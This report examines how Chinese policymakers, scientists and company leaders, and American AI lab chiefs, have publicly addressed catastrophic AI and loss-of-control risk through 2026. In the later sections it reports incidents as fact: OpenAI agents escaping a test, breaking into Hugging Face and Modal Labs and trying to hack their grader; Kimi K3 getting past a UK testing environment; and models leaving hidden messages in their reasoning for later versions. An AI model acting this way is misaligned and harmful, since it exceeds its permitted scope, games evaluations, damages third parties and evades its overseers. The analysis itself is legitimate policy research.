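TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The frameworks list risks and recommend ways to deal with them. They are not binding, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out, but they may indicate which technical standards and regulations will follow. The wording on loss of control has changed with each version.

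| Version | Published | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; a new principle calls for "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | AI already shows signs of accelerating its own improvement; the principle on preventing loss of control remains |

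The wording for the first two versions comes from a Reuters report that NDTV carried in September 2026. In 2024 the drafters said only that they could not rule out a machine becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. Even so, that is a striking scenario for a standards committee's document. Two of its elements, self-copying and power-seeking, were also on the list of red lines that Chinese and foreign scientists had signed in Beijing six months earlier. But neither idea was new, so the drafters could have found them in many other places.

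TC260's second version classifies risks more finely and adds principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), a note from a European project that follows Chinese standards. The internet regulator later published a commentary on its website in which, according to the Reuters report, an expert explained that the new principle was meant to guard against risks that threaten human survival and development. By then the framework also called for "consensus-based guidelines for addressing catastrophic risks", which *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quotes.

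The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), now describes part of the danger as already present. Its preface says that AI has shown a self-accelerating tendency, in which models learn by themselves and recursively improve themselves, and that people should watch carefully whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond human foresight and control. Zheng made a very similar argument at WAIC fourteen months earlier, partly in similar terms.

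The resemblance does not prove that Zheng influenced the text. By September 2026 researchers in both countries were discussing AI that improves itself, and American companies were openly trying to build it. The drafters also phrase the point as a question, and a page later they call promoting innovation the "first priority".

Companies as well as scientists took part in the drafting. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists two institutions linked to the internet regulator, along with unnamed research institutes and companies, among those involved in version 3.0. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, says that "leading enterprises" had also worked on version 2.0. Chinese companies have therefore helped to write official documents that warn of machines escaping human control, though a company can do this without its leaders publicly endorsing the warning.

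### Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026

Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time on 17 July 2026 and gave the opening speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). In the second of his four main points, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". His first point, however, was about innovation and open-source AI, and he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability.

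In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies considers this Xi's first known reference to loss of control that was specifically about AI. He had raised the idea in January, when he talked to the Politburo about future technologies in general. Arcesati says Xi may not have meant what foreign safety researchers mean. Chinese officials also use "controllable" for political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the Party's main theoretical journal ran an essay that described preserving human judgement and power as part of human control.

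Her doubts are reasonable, but Xi used the phrase *fangfan shikong* (防范失控), "prevent loss of control", which is also in the frameworks' principle. TC260 had adopted that principle in September 2025, and the commentary on the regulator's website connected it with human survival. Unless Xi's speechwriters meant something different by the phrase than the regulator did, he was probably referring at least partly to machines that people can no longer stop.

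The wording also shows part of the route the idea took. Before Xi gave the speech, his list of monitoring, warnings and emergency response had appeared in the summary of the Politburo session that Zheng briefed, and *fangfan shikong* had been in the standards committee's text for ten months. This doesn't show who first suggested either phrase, since both officials and scientists write these documents.

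After the speech, the drafters in turn borrowed from Xi. The preface to version 3.0 opens with one of his sentences, word for word in Chinese. The drafters also say they want to answer the four "questions of our times" he had put to the audience, the first of which was how people should get along with thinking machines. The remark about AI that recursively improves itself is not in Xi's speech, so they must have taken it from somewhere else. One possible source is Zhou's working group, which belonged to the same committee.

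Scientists also helped to publicise Xi's remarks. On 18 July, Xue Lan told viewers of state television that Xi's four questions were "precisely the issues" that researchers around the world needed to work on together, according to Fudan University (2026). Xue may well have believed this, but his appearance is evidence that the state finds him useful, and is little evidence of whether he influenced the speech.

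### Did the scientists change policy?

The strongest evidence of the scientists' influence is institutional. They wanted a Chinese counterpart to the foreign safety institutes and got one with government support. Zheng briefed the Politburo, and Zhou leads a group that helps to set national standards. Singer and colleagues took Xi's remarks at the April 2025 session as a sign that people around CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership's thinking. They also noted that these people were still a minority in a policy community focused mainly on development.

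The other explanation is that the state wanted a seat in global talks and gave these experts a platform because they were already welcome there. Singer and colleagues themselves think this was probably the main reason the government backed CnAISDA. MIRI dates China's willingness to engage on global AI governance to at least 2017, before most of the scientists' public warnings. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) also had a diplomatic purpose. Its introduction presents it as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had launched in October 2023. TC260 also publishes its frameworks in English, which suggests they are meant for foreign readers as well as Chinese developers.

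Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another of the DigiChina specialists, attributes the timing to the progress of Chinese models. When the models were well behind, decision-makers in Beijing treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem. Now that they are close to the frontier, leaders who want influence abroad have to show that they share foreign worries. Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic".

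Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives a more sceptical account of the professors' influence. It describes an intense academic debate that seems to have had limited effect on policy, while the government has become more cautious about issuing new binding rules.

These explanations are partly compatible. Officials could have created CnAISDA for diplomatic reasons and then been persuaded by its experts. Rules inside China can help tell the explanations apart, because a government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to make demands on its own companies.

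Those rules have begun to change, mostly for AI agents. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the policy identifies "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing agents' improper behaviour. Users are supposed to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

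But this policy may owe more to recent incidents than to the scientists' warnings. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread rapidly in China, and several agencies issued warnings about leaked data and malicious add-ons. Concordia AI expected the episode to speed up work on standards for agents. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a British government testing environment. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. Officials could have reached that conclusion from news of these incidents, without knowing about IDAIS.

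Security officials had another motive. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua has been working on a related problem, the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. It discussed this with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Munich in February 2026, and published a collection of papers on the subject, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a month later. In July the World Artificial Intelligence Conference called for global crisis mechanisms against such misuse. The timing is only weak evidence that the centre influenced the state, because CnAISDA's launch document had already mentioned terrorists and organised crime in 2025, and any security ministry would worry about them anyway.

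The record shows that scientists had access to the state through advising leaders, helping to found a state-backed network and taking posts in which they can shape standards. It also shows that phrases passed between the Politburo, TC260 and Xi. No published document shows that a scientist's warning caused a particular sentence to appear in a framework or in Xi's speech. The closest evidence is the resemblance between Zheng's talk and version 3.0.

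The scientists have had the least success in influencing the pace of AI development. Chinese policymakers have accepted much of their description of the danger, but not that developers may have to stop. In his speech, Xi proposed neither the slowdown that Zeng wants nor the prohibition on superintelligence that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin asked for. According to The Standard, Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as a powerful technology that they can govern through standards, regulation and state oversight.

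China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard will be a better test of the scientists' influence on the state than another speech. If the final text requires developers to test for deception or self-copying, and not only for data leaks and faulty plug-ins, companies will have to act on warnings they could previously ignore.

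## What Chinese company leaders said about extreme risk up to summer 2026

Chinese companies have helped draft official documents that warn of machines escaping human control, but few of their leaders have given that warning in their own names. Calling the rest silent would obscure what may be very different records. Some may never have mentioned catastrophic risk. Others talk about AI risks but mean job losses or harmful content. A founder may also have said something alarming in a Chinese interview that nobody translated, in which case foreigners would wrongly think he had said nothing.

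### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the Superintelligence Statement, publishes the most useful comparison, a twice-yearly scorecard of AI developers. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the winter edition, which covered eight companies, on 2 December 2025. The newest edition, *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), came out in July 2026, added the French company Mistral and used evidence up to 3 June. Both editions cover DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu (listed as Z.ai).

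The institute's researchers gather evidence on each company from public sources and a questionnaire. In the 2026 edition, they sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for whole domains, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall grade.

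One of the ten indicators on information sharing, "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", measures whether a company and its leaders publicly acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether they raise the subject themselves and back it with evidence. Researchers consider how often, how specifically and how prominently people at the company talk about it. They count blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements, but not technical papers or formal safety policies, which other indicators cover. Companies don't get a separate grade for this indicator, so the written findings are more informative here than the letter grades.

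| Company | Overall grade, 2026 | Information sharing | Finding on extreme-risk communication | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | Among the most consistent and proactive | Signed; safety framework published |
| OpenAI | C | B- | Leaders sometimes discuss it; Altman has become slightly more optimistic | Signed; safety framework published |
| Zhipu | D- | D | Leaders engage with it; company communications do not | Signed; no framework published |
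| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | Company and leaders rarely engage in public | Not signed |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | Leaders do not discuss it; researchers and policy staff engage a little more | Not signed |

The grades don't reliably show which leaders speak publicly about extreme risk. xAI failed along with DeepSeek, although Elon Musk told a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the three failing companies were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. DeepSeek's F reflects its safety work and disclosures as a whole, and its founder's reticence accounts for only a small part of it.

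The written findings support the contrast between the two countries, but those on the Chinese companies rest on very little evidence. Nearly everything in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 entries on Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had already appeared in its winter edition. Over the same months, the institute added new essays, interviews and speeches for the American leaders. The Chinese leaders may have said nothing new in that time, or the researchers may have had trouble finding it. The press reports they link to on DeepSeek are English-language articles from Reuters and the South China Morning Post, and they link to no interview with a leader of Zhipu or Alibaba. They may have read more than they link to, but a leader who spoke only in Chinese could easily look silent in the index.

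The institute also campaigns, and one of its indicators rewards companies for endorsing its own Superintelligence Statement. The panel includes Zeng Yi, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 extinction statement, so people who warn about extreme risk are judging whether companies do enough about it. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and having Zeng on the panel probably helps with the Chinese evidence. The institute does not rate Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance, Moonshot or MiniMax.

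### Zhipu's leaders

Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu have both taken public positions on extreme AI risk. Zhang signed the Beijing red lines and the Superintelligence Statement, and Tang signed the Venice statement and the Global Call for AI Red Lines. According to the Future of Life Institute, both have also acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks and to align superintelligent systems, meaning to make them pursue the goals people want. The institute gives no dates or quotations, so it is unclear whether they argued the point at length or mentioned it in passing.

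Their record consists mostly of signatures. No known speech by either man, or by Zhu Yibo of StepFun, who signed the Shanghai statement, compares with Andrew Yao's remark about humanity being eliminated. Signing a text about loss of control still counts as naming the danger, and all three have done that. But a founder explaining in his own words how his company's models might escape control would be much stronger evidence, and no Chinese founder is known to have done so before September 2026.

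Zhang has also predicted slower progress toward superintelligence than some foreign executives. Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025) reported his forecast of only partial superintelligence by 2030 and noted that Sam Altman had predicted a week earlier that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade.

### DeepSeek's founder and its researcher

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek is the company leader most likely to have said nothing in public about extreme risk. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek's leaders do not discuss extreme risks, and that Liang rarely speaks in public about anything. It also cited a 2025 Reuters report that Beijing had instructed the company "not to engage with the media without approval". If the report is right, Liang's silence about catastrophe is part of a general silence, and outsiders can't infer his opinion from it.

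He does have a way to reach the leadership. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang invited him to comment on a draft of the Government Work Report. Nobody has published what he said, so we don't know whether he raised the dangers of advanced AI. He seems to think very powerful AI is possible, because he has said publicly that DeepSeek is building towards artificial general intelligence. Yang Zhilin has said the same about Moonshot, and Yan Junjie about MiniMax.

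DeepSeek's best-known warning came from Chen Deli, a senior researcher, who spoke at the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. He said he was very positive about the technology but negative about what it could do to society. Gizmodo's *‘I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively.’* reports that he expected AI to threaten jobs in the next decade as it became good enough to replace people. He wanted technology companies to take the role of "defender" when that happened. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying that people would end up "completely freed from work", which might sound good but would "shake society to its core".

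Chen's bleak forecast is about work. Chen did not describe mass death or machines that people can no longer stop in any of these remarks. The institute lists the speech as evidence on extreme risk because its definition of a catastrophe includes "societal-scale disruption". That's defensible, since a society in which nobody works would be unlike any so far, but the listing makes DeepSeek look closer to the debate about extinction than Chen's words do.

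Gizmodo's headline counts Chen as part of "DeepSeek's Leadership", but he is a researcher who does not run the company, and his remarks can't show what its founder, Liang, thinks. Gizmodo also says, citing Reuters, that nobody from DeepSeek had addressed the public since Liang met Xi Jinping at a televised symposium in February 2025. But the Future of Life Institute lists an appearance before Chen's, in September, when DeepSeek's head of AI governance spoke at an open-source conference about "ethical guardrails", a phrase that could refer to almost any kind of harm.

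Gizmodo's writer thought Chen seemed to be repeating the Party line. The setting makes this plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it. Company speakers have also given different messages about jobs. In 2023 Robin Li of Baidu told a conference in Tianjin that large AI models would create jobs rather than reduce them.

### Baidu and Alibaba

Li went further in the same speech, saying that the greatest danger for humanity lay in stagnation and a lack of invention, not in the uncertainty that innovation brings (Ma, 2023, *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC*). He spoke on 18 May 2023, twelve days before the extinction statement came out, so he wasn't answering it, but he ranked the dangers very differently. Since he put stagnation first, he probably did not expect AI to threaten human survival, at least in 2023.

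Li sounded more careful on 26 June, at the Nishan Dialogue on Digital Civilization in Qufu, Shandong province. China Daily (2023) reports that he called for legal frameworks, institutions and ethical standards, and said developers should give priority to preventing risks. He wanted mechanisms that leave room to experiment, adapt and correct course. This approach is sensible for most chatbot problems, which a company can see and fix, but it doesn't work for a disaster that leaves nobody able to correct the mistake. Li was therefore probably thinking of ordinary risks, and his remarks are a good example of an executive discussing the risks of AI without discussing catastrophe.

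We found no statement from Li on loss of control. This is only weak evidence that he has never made one, because he has given many speeches besides these two in his many years running Baidu.

Zhang Yong, then head of Alibaba's cloud business, spoke at the same event in Qufu, along with Li and Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360. *AliCloud, Baidu, and 360 Bosses ‘See Eye to Eye’* (Lv and Liu, 2023) reports that they discussed how to build "safe, controllable" and easy-to-use AI. Zhou posted a photo of himself with the other two and wrote that they agreed. "Controllable" is as ambiguous here as it is in official speeches, so it is unclear what danger the three men had in mind.

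We found no statement on catastrophic risk from Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive. The Future of Life Institute says Alibaba's leaders "rarely" engage with the subject in public, but it doesn't cite an example of them doing so.

Some of Alibaba's researchers do work on the problem. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes a paper from Alibaba's DAMO Academy about supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The researchers had two strong models debate each other, which helped a weaker model learn to judge them and give better feedback when it supervised the training of a stronger one. In such research, the weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves.

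The institute's indicator on extreme-risk communication reasonably excludes technical papers like this one, because very few officials or members of the public will read them. But the paper shows that, despite Wu's apparent silence, some people at Alibaba take the prospect of superhuman AI seriously enough to prepare for it.

### Moonshot, Tencent, ByteDance and MiniMax

In March 2026, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot gave a keynote to a large official audience at the opening of the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing. He spoke about how open-source AI could speed up the search for the limits of intelligence. Li (2026) reported the speech for a Chinese news site in *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟:以底层创新重塑全球AI技术标准,输出智能时代中国方案*. Yang said that making a large model essentially meant turning more energy into intelligence, and that success depended on how efficiently a company did this. He wanted to get more intelligence out of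 limited data, handle long tasks with less waste, and have swarms of agents work together. He also argued that developers should challenge basic components of neural networks that they had treated as standard for about ten years.

Yang expected cooperating agents to bring an exponential jump in ability and discussed them as a way to build a better product. Zhang Ya-Qin saw much the same technology partly as a hazard, and had listed agents among the dangers in his editorial the year before. Yang's speech was about efficiency, and he may discuss danger elsewhere, but no warning of catastrophe from him was found.

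No statements on catastrophic risk were found from Ma Huateng of Tencent, Liang Rubo of ByteDance or Yan Junjie of MiniMax. But the index does not cover their companies, and their Chinese speeches and interviews were not searched thoroughly, so their public positions are unknown.

The founders may have warned about extreme risk in Chinese remarks that no one has translated. No one could confidently say that they never raised the subject without searching their Chinese record, as researchers have done for the scientists. The search would need to include long interviews with Chinese technology journalists and leaked internal speeches, because an executive may be franker there than on a conference stage.

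### What the companies promised

The companies have made stronger statements in writing than most of their leaders have in speech. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed. The signatories agreed to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, to plan what they would do if a model developed them, and to publish a safety framework for managing severe risks. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, alongside companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

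Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. According to Singer, the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. He doesn't name them or report their answers. By early 2025 Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories, so two more had presumably joined after the summit. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had still not signed when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026.

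Zhipu's Zhang Peng was more outspoken than most chief executives, but two years after the company promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, the institute still found none. Of the Seoul promises, this is the one outsiders can most easily check. All five American developers in the index had published a framework, while Mistral, which also signed in Seoul, had not.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including MiniMax and Huawei, signed a pledge from an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. The companies promised to test their models, set up dedicated safety teams, protect their data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and advance research on the safety of frontier AI, particularly agents and robots.

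Some of the Chinese text's wording is identical to the Seoul text's, and Singer thinks Seoul directly inspired it. But the Seoul signatories concentrated on red lines and what to do if a model crosses one, while the Chinese text has more on data security, infrastructure and open-source models. This difference matters for catastrophic risk because a company can run many tests without ever deciding which result would make it stop.

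CAICT appears to have wanted more than signatures from the companies. It asked them to send details of their safety teams and evaluation data by 15 March 2025, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. It also referred to two American company policies on extreme dangers, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so the people running the Chinese pledge were familiar with such policies.

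The updated pledge of July 2025 is hardly more specific. The original clause on frontier research mentioned agents and robots, but Concordia AI found that the new version drops both. Because the clause names no danger, a company could satisfy it by checking either whether its model helps make a biological weapon or whether it helps with bank fraud. CAICT's website summarises 43 common ways of carrying out the promises, but too generally to show what any single company does.

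The number of signatories rose to 22, but none of the five new ones is a leading developer. Honor and Vivo make phones, ZTE makes telecoms equipment, and Sangfor and Qi An-Xin sell security products. A new clause commits the companies to join international dialogue on AI safety. This might be useful because it gives a cautious chief executive an approved reason to discuss the subject with foreigners.

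Reviewers for the index were unimpressed. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba Cloud had published a safety framework by June 2026 either, and the Future of Life Institute criticises all three Chinese companies for leaving existential safety to the government, which it calls "complete passivity". It uses the same sentence for each company. This is too harsh on Zhipu and Alibaba, because in the same edition the institute credits Zhipu with some safeguards for models used inside the company, and Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions.

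Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had been more positive about the government's role. They commended several safety practices that Chinese regulation requires, such as labelling AI content and reporting incidents. But most of these duties concern content. China's 2023 rules on generative AI tell companies to remove unlawful output and report both it and misuse by users to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that this reporting duty isn't directly tied to catastrophic events. Under those rules, a company might not have to report a model that tried to deceive the people testing it.

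## American laboratory chiefs as voices of risk

Since 2023, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have discussed the dangers of advanced AI in testimony, essays and speeches, leaving a much fuller public record than any Chinese founder. But they run only three companies, and other American chief executives have rejected their warnings or said little. Many critics also suspect that the three are protecting their own businesses.

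### From the Senate to the essays of early 2026

Amodei told senators in July 2023 that AI could threaten humanity as a whole, two months after he, Altman and Hassabis signed the extinction statement. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because its leadership did not take such risks seriously. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* focused instead on what AI could do for biology, economic development and peace.

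Amodei returned to the dangers in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the 38-page essay as a warning that superhuman AI could cause civilisation-scale damage unless people act quickly and sensibly. Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and doubted that its institutions were mature enough to use it. Quartz counted twelve uses of his phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate, working together at machine speed. In June he called the risks "undeniable" in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and complained that political institutions moved far too slowly for the technology.

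Altman sounded less worried in these months. In July, Axios was still calling him a leading proponent of accelerating AI.

### The Hugging Face breach and the employees' letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later told a podcast that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

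A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. No company or country wanted to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

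The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Amodei, all from companies that build frontier AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The total had risen to 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. He noted that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the laboratory Safe Superintelligence, had signed. Employees of DeepMind and Meta signed too, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

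The letter describes loss of control, so Amodei's signature counts as a company leader's statement on catastrophic risk. The letter doesn't mention extinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi considers this omission clever because people could sign without agreeing on how bad things might get.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI wrote in its endorsement, which thezvi reproduces, that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Amodei soon decided that it was time to do so.

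### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and said that two developments had convinced him. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that this, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

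Amodei was also worried by the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had gone after targets nobody had assigned to them and had tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. They did little damage, but he thought that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Warnings of this kind do not usually include a date, but his is about what a swarm could do, so a year without such an attack would not disprove it.

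His plan has three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, roughly the access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination may be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
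- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thinks the pause that others proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He believes that models now have faults worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

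He did not want China to use that time to overtake the United States. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backed restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wanted measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. This part of the plan was easy for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times to criticise.

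### Replies from Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Nadella

Altman wrote the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access. A day later he disagreed with Amodei about antitrust waivers, which Amodei had requested so that rivals could coordinate. Altman thought companies could begin the work without an exemption or new legislation. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected these and other replies.

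Elon Musk, who had warned about AI before and signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, wrote, "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That is a different policy from Amodei's. Amodei was alarmed by companies using AI to build better AI and by agents breaking out of a test. Both happened before any product release, so withholding a finished model from customers would do little about either.

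Hassabis said the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work. He mentioned his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body, which would develop ways to test models and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests relevant to national security. He did not describe the disaster such institutions should prevent, so his signature on the extinction statement is still better evidence of his concern about catastrophe.

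Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors and announced a code of conduct for the company's models, but he did not name a catastrophe that AI might cause. He also wrote at length about spreading AI's benefits and about customers who depend too heavily on one provider. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, was more specific about what could go wrong. He cited an incident in which OpenAI found that its models had altered their own written reasoning to leave messages for later versions, according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*.

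### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September, eleven days after the essay, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting that France convened. Amodei said, in almost the same words he had used in the Senate in 2023, that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". He was referring to terrorists who use AI to create biological weapons, and to models whose capabilities grow beyond their developers' control. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists his requests: agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better methods of evaluation and verification, and an international system for reporting serious incidents.

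Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports. This was a very prominent place for a sitting chief executive to raise that risk. He also worried that technological power would end up in too few hands. He rejected both "blind optimism" and "doomerism" and said OpenAI would look for a middle path.

At the Council's 2023 debate, Zeng Yi had given a more extreme warning than Anthropic. Now the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning the Council about risks to humanity and loss of control.

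Their own government did not welcome international rules. The day before the Council meeting, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). At the meeting, his science adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted countries mainly to share good practice.

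Two other speakers challenged the laboratories. Yoshua Bengio agreed that the dangers were "real and imminent", but told governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as saying that the companies' own choices created the race. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said his company had been attacked by AI and had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools were more restricted. He saw the attack as a reason for more open-source AI.

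### American leaders who disagree

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, is the most outspoken opponent of these warnings among American company leaders. Most of the leading laboratories depend on Nvidia's chips. In August 2026 he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) recalls in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. In September he told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that it was irresponsible to scare people. The figure covers only the next few years, but zero is still an extraordinary level of confidence.

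Huang also wanted the United States to "go as fast as we can", although he said Nvidia would never deliver anything unsafe, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He too has money at stake, because a slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips and the export restrictions that Amodei supports limit what the company can sell in China.

Amazon's position is milder. A spokesperson said the company saw no need to choose between progress and safety, and that developers should release models only after rigorous testing. The spokesperson was speaking for the company, so the statement does not show what Amazon's chief executive thinks.

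Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has a less clear position. He took no visible part in the warnings that Amodei and Altman gave, and The Indian Express's collection of replies to Amodei includes nothing from him, though he may have commented elsewhere. Some of his employees had signed the July letter.

Only some American chief executives warn about catastrophe. Amodei, Altman and Musk clearly do, and Hassabis counts mainly because of the statement he signed in 2023. The heads of the largest American technology groups have been more reserved, and Huang contradicts the warnings.

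### Are the warnings good for business?

Some critics think the warnings are advertising. Huang asked what better way there was "to create demand than to create a problem", and said the laboratories were stressing security because they planned to sell cybersecurity products. A company that warns of its product's dangerous power also advertises that power to customers. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when the September essay appeared, which added to the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's great concern about AI was not enough to make him delay the share sale.

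Others think the leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by any other name". He has a point about the incentives, because if every company slows down by the same amount, the leaders keep their lead. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign an earlier open letter defending open models. In Anthropic's response to that letter, Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which would hurt cheaper rivals, though he said Anthropic had never supported banning open-weight models.

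The investor David Sacks asked why the companies needed government help when they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. This objection is less convincing than it sounds, because competition law may forbid such an agreement, and a company that holds back alone may only hand the lead to someone less careful. But the companies could still do more on their own than they have, which was also Bengio's point.

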